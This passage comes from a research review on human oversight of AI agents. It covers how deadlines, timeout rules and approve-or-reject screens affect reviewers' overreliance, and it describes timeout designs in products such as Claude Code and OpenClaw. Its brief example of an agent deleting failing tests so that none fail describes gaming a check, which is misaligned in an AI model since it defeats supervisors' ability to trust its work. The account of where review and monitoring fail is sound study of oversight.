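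Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles with no AI, and a smaller group had no AI help at all. The timed shifts had one clock for the whole shift and another that suggested 60 seconds per alien. People who had already answered got a suggested 20 seconds to revise.

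In the first experiment, 159 people each worked four five-minute shifts, with the timers on in alternate shifts. Among those who saw the AI's advice first, overreliance was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). In the second experiment, 316 people each worked a single 20-minute shift, either with timers throughout or without any. Among those who saw the advice first, overreliance was 0.41 without timers and 0.59 with them (p = 0.008).

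| Second experiment | Overreliance, untimed → timed | Accuracy, untimed → timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed → timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 |
| AI's advice first | 0.41 → 0.59 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 |
| Own answer first | 0.36 → 0.44 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 |
| Random mixture | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 |

The results of the two experiments are more similar than their p-values suggest. With timers on, overreliance was almost the same in both (0.56 and 0.59). The main difference is in the untimed figure, which was ten points higher in the first experiment, where most people had already worked a timed shift or were about to. The timer was also less of a constraint in that experiment. Its suggested limit was 60 seconds, and people in the untimed shifts took an average of 48 seconds per puzzle when the advice came first. In the second experiment, the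 untimed average was 76 seconds.

Overreliance rose by 18 points but accuracy fell by only 0.03, partly because the AI fell short on just 40% of puzzles. The rise therefore affected about 7% of all puzzles, and on half of those the AI's answer still earned half the credit. Participants would not have solved all of the others by themselves either. People without any AI scored only 0.51 when hurried, so for many of them a recommendation with an average score of 0.70 was better than their own answer would have been.

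This is the speed-accuracy trade-off, in which faster work contains more mistakes, though with the AI people gave up unusually little accuracy for the extra speed. At the average speeds, someone who saw the advice first would finish about 16 puzzles in an untimed shift and 29 in a timed one, earning roughly 12 and 22 points. They would also accept about 2.6 of the AI's inferior answers in the untimed shift and 6.9 in the timed one. The timed shift is far better if a bad prescription merely earns nothing, but the untimed shift is better if each accepted error also does harm worth more than about two good prescriptions. A hospital would want to know which case applies before adding a timer.

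Without timers, people overrelied on advice-first recommendations more when they got them occasionally, as part of the random mixture, than when they got them every time. Earlier researchers had also found this and called it a scarcity effect. It disappeared under the timers, perhaps because the hurried participants were already relying on the AI about as much as they ever would.

Individual habits also mattered. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into a more reliant half and a less reliant half, and people's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in during the last ten. The less reliant half did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, even under time pressure. On hard puzzles in the timed mixture, the more reliant half scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. Because the researchers chose to split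 the group in half, these results don't show that there are two distinct types of person. But an average effect of 18 points can hide some reviewers who hardly change and others who stop checking.

### Hurried habits persist

Swaroop and colleagues think the first experiment found so little because people kept working as if they were still being timed. Participants who did an untimed shift, then a timed one, then another untimed one answered much faster in the second untimed shift than in the first, and generally worked as they had with the timers on. Participants' behaviour in a timed first shift predicted how they behaved later, but how much they overrelied on the AI in an untimed first shift did not.

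Practice could instead explain at least the speed. By the second untimed shift, everyone had spent at least five more minutes learning how the puzzles work, and would probably have become quicker even without a timer.

*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) describes an experiment that can separate the effects of time pressure from those of practice. Seventy-two students looked for targets over two sessions with the help of an aid that was right 95% of the time. The four groups covered every combination of hurried and unhurried sessions, so one group got the practice without any time pressure. Students who had been hurried in the first session kept complying with the aid in the second, even when they had time to overrule it, and they performed just as well as before.

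The aid was good enough that the students were right to learn to comply with it, but they seem to have learned this only because haste forced them to try it. Someone who learns to comply during a busy week might keep doing so with a different task or a worse aid, though neither experiment tested this. Both experiments suggest that a manager who removes a deadline shouldn't expect staff to start checking again on their own, and that a trial which switches a timer on and off for the same staff will probably underestimate the timer's effect.

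### When deferring to the AI is the right response

The students' experience is consistent with earlier work on target detection. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulation of an uncrewed aircraft, and varied the time available and the aid's reliability. Under time pressure, participants depended on the aid more. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but their performance suffered when it was unreliable.

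Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, explain how time pressure could help. In a previous experiment, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, and this underreliance made them do worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure followed the aid and did as well as it or better. When Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the targets were to find, the benefit of time pressure was smaller for easy ones. That makes sense, because people can find easy targets themselves and so lose less by ignoring the aid.

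A little arithmetic shows how the same change in behaviour can help in one case and hurt in another. Let r be the share of recommendations that are right, and suppose that haste makes people accept a further share g of the right ones and a further share b of the wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to a correct decision, then

Change in accuracy = r × g − (1 − r) × b

Suppose haste adds 10 points to the acceptance of right recommendations and 20 points to the acceptance of wrong ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy rises by 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 points. If it is right 60% of the time, accuracy falls by 2 points, even though overreliance increased by the same amount in both cases. Haste can therefore look beneficial in a study that reports only overall performance, even when people catch fewer errors than before. Those missed errors matter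 more than overall performance when a supervisor's job is to stop rare disasters.

Having an aid doesn't always protect people from the effects of time pressure. In Rieger and Manzey's search task, time pressure made people worse at finding targets when they worked alone but not when they had the reliable aid. But people working with the aid always did worse than the aid by itself, regardless of time pressure. In the luggage task of Rieger and colleagues, where the aid was right 85% of the time, having it made performance worse overall, and people given 5 seconds detected weapons less well than people given 10.

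Researchers disagree about how to interpret this literature. Salatino and colleagues cite another luggage-screening experiment, which gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds, as evidence that time pressure may increase overreliance, while Rosbach and colleagues cite it as an example of people relying on automation less when time is short.

### Accept or reject in twelve seconds

Tatasciore and Loft used the task most like an approval screen in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. An automated aid recommended which of several uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission, and participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the recommendation. With 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. Salatino and colleagues, describing the same experiment, report that people caught fewer of the aid's errors when they had less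 time.

Tatasciore and Loft also varied how much information the aid gave about its proposal. More information helped people use the aid accurately, but it didn't cancel out the harm from the shorter deadline, presumably because people need time to read it. A fuller explanation may therefore not make up for a short countdown. Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account would predict much the same.

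In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people classified reviews as spam or genuine with an AI's advice, under time limits and financial incentives and with different kinds of explanation. Some combinations of pressure and explanation improved their use of the advice, and others worsened it. These mixed results aren't surprising, since sorting spam is a low-stakes task and, on the cost-benefit account, a bonus encourages checking while a deadline discourages it. But they count against the idea that pressure by itself makes people careless.

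The drone experiment doesn't show whether a deadline makes people accept more AI errors, because the paper doesn't break down the results by whether the AI's advice was right. The officers attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of the morally difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the 4-second limit on these percentages. But like an approval rate, the attack rate could stay the same even if officers followed both good and bad advice more closely. In the morally difficult scenarios, it is also hard to say which advice was right.

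The officers did feel less responsible with the shorter deadline and with the AI. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4 seconds, and it fell from 75 without the AI to 69 with it. Salatino and colleagues take the effect of the deadline as support for the view that time pressure may lead to overreliance. It is weak support, because people can feel slightly less responsible for a decision they didn't have time to consider even if they followed no one's advice.

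### Time to look and time to reconsider

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found the result that fits worst with the usual view. In their experiment, people worked on problems that involved either spatial reasoning or estimating the number of objects. They gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The researchers separately limited the time people had to work on the problem before their first answer (observation time) and the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion (final decision time).

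Shortening the observation time had different effects in the two kinds of task. The final decision time had a clearer effect, as people were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to think about its suggestion. They generally stuck to their first answers, and they kept more control over the outcome in tasks that engaged their reasoning more.

This makes sense when the person already has an answer, because changing it takes time. They have to read the suggestion, compare it with their own reasoning and admit a mistake, so if time runs out, they keep their original answer. A short deadline at this stage would protect people from bad advice but also stop them from using good advice. The published summary reports how often people followed the AI but doesn't separate right suggestions from wrong ones, so the extra agreement could be overreliance, a sensible correction of first impressions,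 or both.

Hua and colleagues limited only the time people had to look at the evidence. Their 129 participants saw two photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and said whether they showed the same person. After the photographs disappeared, participants saw the answer from a simulated face-recognition system, then gave a final answer with no time limit. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their minds in 17.7% of cases after a 2-second look and 14.8% after a 10-second look.

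Hua and colleagues point out that this need not mean people are more willing to defer. People who see a face for 2 seconds make more mistakes, so they disagree with an accurate system more often and have more chances to switch to its answer. The reported averages imply that first answers were right about 63% of the time after 2 seconds and 68% after 10. If people were about as accurate on the cases the system got wrong as on the rest, they would have disagreed with it in roughly 39% and 35% of cases. On those estimates, they changed their answer in about 45% of disagreements after the short look and 42% after the long one, so most of the extra reliance came from having less information.

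The participants did not accept significantly more of the system's errors when hurried, but there were only two such errors at each viewing time, too few to rule out a real increase. When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict cut people's accuracy by 44% after a 2-second look, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10, which is somewhat consistent with the usual view that time pressure makes people accept more errors. The experiment is stronger evidence that giving people more time doesn't solve the problem. Even after 10 seconds with the photographs, participants were 79.8% accurate with the system's help, while the system alone was 92.3% accurate. They adopted some of its errors and overruled some of its correct verdicts.

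### Reconciling the results

Most of these findings fit the simple hypothesis that time pressure makes people more likely to keep the answer already in front of them. When the AI's recommendation comes first, they therefore rely on it more. This matches the 18-point rise in the second alien-medicine experiment, the heavier weight on the AI's estimate in pathology (where the experts saw that estimate from the start of the second round) and the missed errors in Tatasciore and Loft's accept-or-reject task. If people have already committed to their own answer, having less time to reconsider makes them agree with the AI less, as Cao and colleagues found.

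Under the hypothesis, the timers should have reduced overreliance among people who answered first in the alien-medicine task, but it rose slightly, from 0.36 to 0.44. The timers limited both the first answer and the revision. A rushed first answer is easier to give up, which would increase reliance, while rushing the revision would reduce it. Swaroop and colleagues didn't limit the two stages separately, so it isn't possible to tell from their figures how much each contributed.

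An approval prompt usually resembles the advice-first experiments, because the reviewer sees the AI's proposal before forming a view. The evidence suggests that short deadlines make people accept more errors in this setup, but only one large experiment shows this directly, and its participants were novices prescribing for fictional aliens. Whether the extra acceptance does harm overall depends on how reliable the AI is.

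People searched less under deadlines, and some habits persisted after the deadline was gone, which supports the case for protecting the reviewer's attention. The alien-medicine doctors gave up 0.03 in accuracy to work almost twice as fast, which supports the cost-benefit account. That account can also explain why the target-spotting students kept complying with an excellent aid. The results for unreliable aids in Rice and colleagues' study are harder for it to explain. People who weigh costs and benefits well should rely less on a poor aid, yet performance got worse under time pressure. This isn't decisive, because hurried people search badly with or without an aid, and their performance might have fallen even if they had used it perfectly.

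People with no timer still accepted 41% of the AI's inferior prescriptions. Removing the deadline reduced overreliance only from very high to high, so an agency can't show that its human review works just by giving reviewers more time.

An experiment to settle this question would give people an approve-or-reject task and independently vary four things: whether they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, how long they can examine the case, how long they can consider the recommendation, and how reliable the AI is. Each participant should work under only one deadline, because habits formed under time pressure carry over to other conditions, and should see at least ten wrong recommendations. A group working without AI would show how accurate people are on their own under the same deadlines. The researchers would record how often people accept right recommendations, how often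 they accept wrong ones, and whether they open the evidence.

People under a deadline are managing their time sensibly if they defer more only when the AI is better than they would be alone in the same time. If they defer just as much to an AI that is worse than they are, they are using a rule of thumb. To tell these apart, an experiment should include some wrong recommendations with errors that anyone can see in two seconds. People who miss more of those errors under a 12-second limit must have stopped looking, since they had time to find them. A second session could remove the deadline and make the AI less reliable without announcing it. If reviewers went back to checking, that would show that they drop the habit when it no longer helps them.

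## What should happen when nobody answers in time?

A designer who puts a deadline on an approval request also has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. The machine can carry out the proposed action, keep waiting, or move to a state the designer considers safe, usually by dropping the action.

Silence counts as a yes if the machine goes ahead, as "not yet" if it waits, and as a no if it drops the action. Each rule applies the same way whether the person is at lunch, halfway through reading the request, or content with what they have read.

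### Which errors each rule makes likely

Suppose again that an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous. In this example, the user answers 70% of requests before the deadline and is equally likely to answer in time whether the action is safe or dangerous. Of the actions they review, they approve every safe one and reject half of the dangerous ones.

| When time runs out, the agent | Dangerous actions that run | Safe actions refused | Safe actions delayed |
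|---|---|---|---|
| goes ahead | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| waits for an answer | 10 | 0 | 294 |
| drops the action | 7 | 294 | 0 |

Under every rule, the user wrongly approves 7 of the 14 dangerous actions they answer in time. The rules differ in what happens to the six dangerous actions they don't answer in time. If the system goes ahead without an answer, all six run. If it waits, the user can review them later and catches three. If it drops unanswered actions, it stops all six, along with 294 safe ones.

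Dropping an action isn't always safe, though. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun. Waiting can also do harm, because the files may change before anyone answers and the plan may no longer fit them.

The table is also based on the assumption that people check equally well under all three rules. But hurried people tend to accept more errors when the AI's proposal comes first, and the rule affects who has a reason to hurry. Slow readers lose the chance to object if silence counts as approval, and those who want the work done may click "approve" before they finish reading if silence counts as rejection. Waiting for an answer is the only rule that removes both reasons to hurry.

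### Consent without understanding

In a survey of 206 airline pilots, most preferred management by consent, where the automation can't act until the pilot agrees, and the reason they gave most often was control. When they imagined high workload, high time pressure or a task that wasn't critical, their preferences shifted towards management by exception, where the automation acts unless the pilot stops it.

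The shift for non-critical tasks is easy to defend, since a mistake that nobody stops does little damage. The shift under workload and time pressure is more worrying, because busy pilots gain the most from not having to answer but are also the least likely to notice a bad action in time to veto it. About 78% of the pilots said that automation had surprised them, and many said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. The survey recorded the pilots' preferences, which may not match the conditions under which they perform well.

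Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well consent works in practice. Thirty pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation proposed actions, which the pilots could disallow. Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot object or step in, but the pilots often failed to detect it, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed.

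Some conflicts came from incompatible goals within the clearance. For example, a controller might tell an aircraft to be both much lower and much slower by a certain point. It is hard to lose speed in a steep descent, so the pilot may be able to tell from the instruction alone that it won't work. Other conflicts came from the way the automated systems carried out a reasonable clearance. For instance, loading a new route might erase a speed limit the pilot had entered earlier. The pilot couldn't tell this from the clearance and would have to predict it from knowledge of the software.

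The pilots did worst on this second type, and they were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. People check a proposal against what they think should happen, so they may notice that an expected step is missing but have nothing to compare an unexpected extra step with. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting its behaviour.

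Under management by consent, the machine therefore could not act until a pilot agreed, but the pilot could agree without knowing what the action would do. Time pressure made detection worse, so removing the deadline would have helped, but pilots still would not have seen the side effects that the display left out. They may be even worse at detecting conflicts on ordinary flights. Every descent in the experiment contained a conflict, which gave them more reason to be suspicious than they have when conflicts are rare.

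These results don't show that management by exception would have been safer, because a pilot who can't spot a conflict when asked for consent is unlikely to spot it during a countdown.

### The double bind of stepping in

Management by exception began as advice to factory managers. In 1911, the management theorist Frederick Taylor recommended that an assistant go through the reports and point out whatever was unusually good or bad, leaving the manager free to think about policy. In the 1990s, aviation planners wanted a similar arrangement for air traffic controllers. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

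Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, tested this before anyone had built it. They showed four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a mock radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft had just reported that it was starting to climb when it lost its radio and stopped transmitting its altitude. The group had to decide what to do under the proposed rules, with no time limit.

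One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft at once. The others objected that this would cause "a mad scramble" and use more airspace than necessary. Another idea was to have every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a busy controller couldn't listen to them all. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would leave them mixed in with others that were still choosing their own paths. A general warning would have helped little because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

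Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early on, the controller has little evidence of a problem and doesn't know which aircraft it will affect, so any intervention has to be broad. Broad restrictions slow traffic, overload the controller and annoy pilots who see no reason for them. Later, the evidence justifies stepping in, but the controller has little time left to take detailed control of a few aircraft in a situation that is already getting worse.

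An alarm doesn't solve this problem, because someone has to choose the level of danger that sets it off, and Dekker and Woods argue that it typically sounds too early or too late. When it does sound, the human goes from handling nothing to handling everything. Dekker and Woods would prefer a machine that continuously shows how hard it is working to keep things on track, so that the supervisor can ask questions and get involved gradually.

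Practice may not make this much easier either. After a late intervention that only just works, a controller steps in earlier next time. But after stepping in early, the controller can't see whether it was necessary, and so may slowly go back to waiting until the next close call.

Six people's discussion of an incident on paper can't show how often controllers would fail, though Dekker and Woods report the same trade-offs from other incidents in their series. The group reached no agreement even with no time limit, which suggests that lack of time was not the only difficulty.

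The double bind applies more to long tasks than to single actions. Someone with thirty seconds to veto one command knows what is about to happen and when. Supervising an agent as it rewrites a large program is harder, because after the first strange edit the agent may still be following a sensible plan, and after the fiftieth, stopping it leaves the program half rewritten. Dekker and Woods draw a useful distinction between anomalies and exceptions. A failing test is an anomaly, which the agent may well fix. If the agent starts deleting tests so that none fail, its poor handling of the anomaly is an exception, and the supervisor needs to know about it.

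### Four aircraft and a thirty-second veto

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested management by exception in a simulation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four uncrewed aircraft that had to destroy a series of ground targets within short time windows. Three people used each of four versions of the software. In three versions, an aircraft that reached its target circled there until the operator ordered it to arm and fire. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action during a countdown of up to 30 seconds.

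The aircraft spent the least time waiting for human attention under the fourth version. Its operators also had the highest average score, although the advantage was only marginally significant overall. The only clear difference was in the busier of two half-hour sessions, when they outscored operators using a version that forecast periods of heavy workload and suggested ways to relieve them. This was partly because the forecasts led those operators to rework the whole schedule while more urgent jobs piled up.

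The waiting rule hurt performance in this task because a late attack was worthless. Aircraft waited mostly because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed anything. Across the four versions, this accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. One operator left an aircraft circling for over seven minutes, and it missed its three remaining targets. A system that waits for people therefore needs a good way of getting their attention.

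Letting the system act without an answer from the operator was dangerous when headquarters cancelled a target. A red message and a sound announced each cancellation, and the operator then had to make sure that nothing fired. Across all twelve people, the aircraft destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier session. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan list such strikes as a drawback of management by exception and suggest that its operators had become complacent.

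The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. The operators who gave every order themselves, working from a plain table of times, destroyed the most cancelled targets, and the differences among the versions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.88). The causes did differ, because an operator working by hand had to order a wrong strike, perhaps out of routine, while under management by exception a wrong strike went ahead if the operator did nothing.

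In the fourth version, operators correctly cancelled an arming or firing action 13 times. They used the countdown's veto box for only five of these and generally deleted the target from the aircraft's plan for the rest, although this took more steps. The researchers take this as a sign that the operators understood the situation well. It also suggests that people who supervise automation should be able to change its plan as well as veto its next step.

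None of the four versions was management by consent, because in the other three the operator started each attack rather than approving one the computer proposed. So the experiment doesn't show how a "fire?" button with no time limit would have compared. The researchers point out that bombing the wrong target is probably far worse than missing the right one. They recommend keeping the high level of automation for routine tasks and finding another arrangement for critical ones.

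### Timeout rules in current AI agents

Companies that make AI agents have begun to use different rules for different requests when nobody answers. Devin goes ahead with its plan after 30 seconds without an answer, while the editor Cursor rejects a request to switch modes if nobody answers within 15 seconds. Other products use several rules at once.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews most risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* describes an exception for commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. For these commands, the terminal shows the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If the user doesn't answer in time, Claude Code refuses the command and gives the model instructions for what to do instead, so an unattended session can continue with other work.

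Two details of this design help distinguish a slow reader from an absent one. Pressing any key stops the countdown, and the prompt then stays open for as long as the user needs. After three such prompts expire unanswered, Claude Code immediately refuses any further deletion of this kind until the user sends a new message. Users can also write rules that require a prompt for particular commands, and if a critical deletion matches one of these rules, its prompt has no time limit.

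Claude Code also asks multiple-choice questions when it isn't sure what the user wants. It used to continue after a while without an answer, but Anthropic changed the default so that it waits, and users who want a timeout now have to turn it on. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, a post on an engineering blog, warns that with a timeout on, the agent proceeds with whichever option is selected when time runs out, which may not be the one the user intended.

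Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's tools can let a request wait indefinitely. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, the program can also shut down and resume later from its saved session. This saves the cost of keeping a computer running, but someone who answers after a weekend may be approving an action that is no longer appropriate.

OpenClaw is an agent that people can message through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. In OpenClaw's *Ask user*, an ordinary question expires after 15 minutes by default, and the agent then continues on its "best judgment". If the agent needs a person to do something it can't, such as signing in to a website, and that request expires, any work that depends on it stays blocked while the agent continues with the rest. When a command needs approval but there is no screen to show the prompt on, OpenClaw's *exec approvals*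 refuses the command by default, although the owner can choose a looser rule.

The 15-minute rule for ordinary questions is odd because it applies to the decisions where the agent's own judgment is the poorest substitute for the user's answer. OpenClaw instructs the agent to ask only about decisions that belong to the user and to work out everything else itself. The risk is limited because even a real answer gives the agent no additional permissions, so a guess won't unlock a command that still needs approval. But a wrong guess could still waste hours of work or lead the agent to send a permitted message to the wrong person.

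### The same silence, two different actions

Suppose an agent working overnight on a programming project makes two requests at midnight, while its user is asleep. It wants to reorganise the test files in a separate copy of the code, and it wants to delete an old customer database to free up disk space. The user could undo the reorganisation in a few minutes, at a cost of $20. No other copy of the database exists, and losing it would cost $50,000 if someone later needed it.

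Say that each request has a one in 20 chance of being a mistake, that the user would catch 60% of mistakes, and that waiting until morning wastes $60 worth of overnight work per request. The inequality for deciding whether a check is worthwhile applies here too, with the cost of delay in place of the cost of checking:

- For the test files, waiting saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $20 = $0.60 on average and costs $60.
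- For the database, waiting saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $1,500 on average and costs $60.

With these error rates, waiting is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than $2,000, so the agent should go ahead with the test files and leave the database alone. A single rule for both requests would either lose a night's work to protect files that anyone can restore or risk a valuable database to save $60.

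In the database case, the agent could skip the deletion and continue with whatever fits in the remaining space, which is better than stopping until morning and might waste only $15 of the night's work. Claude Code does much the same when its countdown expires.

Even if the agent waits until the user has had a night's sleep, the user will miss 40% of mistakes, so the expected loss from the deletion is still 0.05 × 0.4 × $50,000 = $1,000. If the agent could instead move the database to cheap storage for a month, the deletion would become reversible, and going ahead without an answer would be reasonable. Where designers can make an action reversible like this, doing so helps more than any choice of timeout.

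Sometimes waiting for an answer causes harm that people can't undo. If the agent notices at 3 a.m. that an unknown account is copying customer records, it might propose to lock the account. Unlocking it in the morning takes a minute, but nobody can get stolen records back. In this case the agent should ask, allow a short time for a veto, and lock the account if nobody objects.

Any such scheme depends on software recognising which actions are irreversible. Anthropic warns that its check for critical deletions can miss some commands, which are then treated like any others and may run without a prompt.

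## Does an approve-or-reject choice weaken scrutiny?

The simplest approval screens let reviewers only approve or reject the AI's recommendation. This could weaken scrutiny in three ways. Reviewers see the AI's answer first, so they judge it before they have a view of their own. They can't correct a detail, say how sure they are or ask a question. And approving may take less effort than rejecting, if a rejection needs a written reason or leaves the reviewer to do the job by hand.

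When reviewers see the AI's answer and what responses they can give are separate design choices. A company could hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has entered one and still offer only "approve" and "reject" buttons, or show the answer at once and add an "edit" button. Most of the experiments test when the answer is shown, and they suggest that people who see it first agree with it more, whether it is right or wrong. Experiments on the range of responses mostly measure whether people will use an algorithm, and provide little evidence of how carefully they check it. The most useful evidence on effort comes from the records of two government systems.

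### Answering before the AI does

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing in an experiment where 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a menu of about ten, then picked a substitute from a second menu. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

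| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same wrong choice as the AI | – | 64% | 48% |

People without AI got about half of the difficult meals right, so the wrong suggestions led many people away from an answer they could have found. Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to those suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people in the forcing groups were correct less often when the AI was right (about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once).

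The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether committing to an answer matters or whether any delay before the advice would work as well. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, when the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% correct, while the rest went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The people who gained most were already the better performers.

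*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) varied only when experts saw the AI's advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars examined X-rays of 40 dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings each dog's X-rays showed. A red triangle marked each finding the AI predicted. Eleven radiologists saw the triangles from the start. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before revealing the triangles, and could then revise it.

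The final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings when radiologists saw the flags from the start and 89% when they made a diagnosis before seeing them. Both figures are weak evidence of the AI's influence, because most dogs had few of the 33 findings. The form began with every finding set to "no", and a radiologist who submitted it unchanged would have agreed with the AI 89% of the time. That radiologist would also have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group.

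The flagged findings are more informative. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start recorded 71% of flagged findings as present, and those who diagnosed first recorded 65%. A flag appeared only when the AI's confidence reached 60%, so Fogliato and colleagues could also compare findings just below and just above that threshold. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start recorded 20% of the findings just below it and 48% of those just above, while those who diagnosed first recorded 25% and 40%. The X-rays themselves are unlikely to differ that much over a few points of confidence, so the flag probably caused a good part of the larger jump among radiologists who saw it from the start.

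Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice rarely changed it. They revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional diagnoses, equivalent to about 5% of their initial disagreements with the AI. The AI was right on 94% of findings and they were right on 90%, so they must have rejected a lot of correct advice. They also rated the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with it.

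Answering first made little difference to speed, with the two groups averaging 189 and 191 seconds per dog. With 19 people whose speeds varied widely, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but it showed no sign of the large slowdown the researchers had expected.

### Why later advice cuts both ways

When reviewers decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, they become less willing to accept its advice, whether good or bad. They already have an answer to defend, and people need a stronger reason to abandon an answer than to adopt one when they have none. Deciding first gives them no new information about which recommendations are wrong, so the net effect, as with deadlines, depends on how often the AI is right.

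The radiologists' results illustrate this for the findings on which experts seldom disagree. When the AI was wrong about these, accuracy was 62% for radiologists who saw the flags from the start and 66% for those who diagnosed first. When the AI was right, accuracy was 96% and 94%, respectively. If the AI is right about 940 of every 1,000 findings, diagnosing first would catch between two and three more of its errors but reject about 19 more of its correct answers. That is worth doing only if an accepted error is at least about eight times as harmful as a rejected correct answer. This ratio is only a rough guide because the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The same calculation would apply to an approval screen for an agent with a low error rate.

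Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, also conclude from three experiments that showing advice later can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict at once for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key on only 27% of those pairs. With the verdict hidden until they asked for it, they did slightly worse when the AI was right and somewhat better when it was wrong, though there were too few wrong verdicts to be sure of the improvement.

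Another experiment supports the conclusion less well. Its 86 participants saw the AI's verdict beside some pairs. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change.

| Share of all decisions | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict they saw | 2.1% | 0.9% |
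| Gave the same wrong answer as the AI, so never saw its verdict | – | 1.9% |
| Correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |

By this count, people who answered first rejected fewer right verdicts. They also accepted fewer of the wrong verdicts they saw, but they gave the same wrong answer as the AI more often in total (2.8% of decisions compared with 2.1%), because the system showed them nothing when its verdict matched their wrong answer. With the plain formula, which divides by all of the AI's errors, overreliance rose from 28% to 38%. Underreliance fell from 6% to 4%. These results are the reverse of what Kokje and colleagues conclude overall.

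Their conclusion comes from cases where people disagreed with the AI. People kept their answer in 84% of these cases when the AI was wrong and 41% when it was right. The 41% covers only pairs that people had already got wrong by themselves, so it is not comparable with the 6% for all pairs. People were also less confident when they accepted right advice than when they rejected wrong advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats.

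Together, the experiments support a decide-first design when accepting an error is much worse than refusing a good recommendation. The reduction in overreliance can be modest, as in the untimed alien-medicine task, where answering first lowered it only from 0.41 to 0.36. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns plans that an AI proposes for writing tasks, also warns that too much friction can increase mental load and reduce performance or trust.

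### Making people wait with the answer in view

A designer can also slow people down after they have seen the AI's answer. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, did this in a task with two possible answers. People read ten facts about a student, saw an AI's prediction and said whether the student would pass or fail a course. The researchers varied only the time allowed, keeping the order of events and the range of answers the same. People couldn't move on until the time had run out.

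In the first experiment, 47 people had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. The researchers reversed the AI's prediction for eight students whom it had classified correctly. People disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions only about 10% of the time, however long they had. So the extra time here seems to have helped people find errors without making them more likely to reject the other predictions, which decide-first designs often fail to do.

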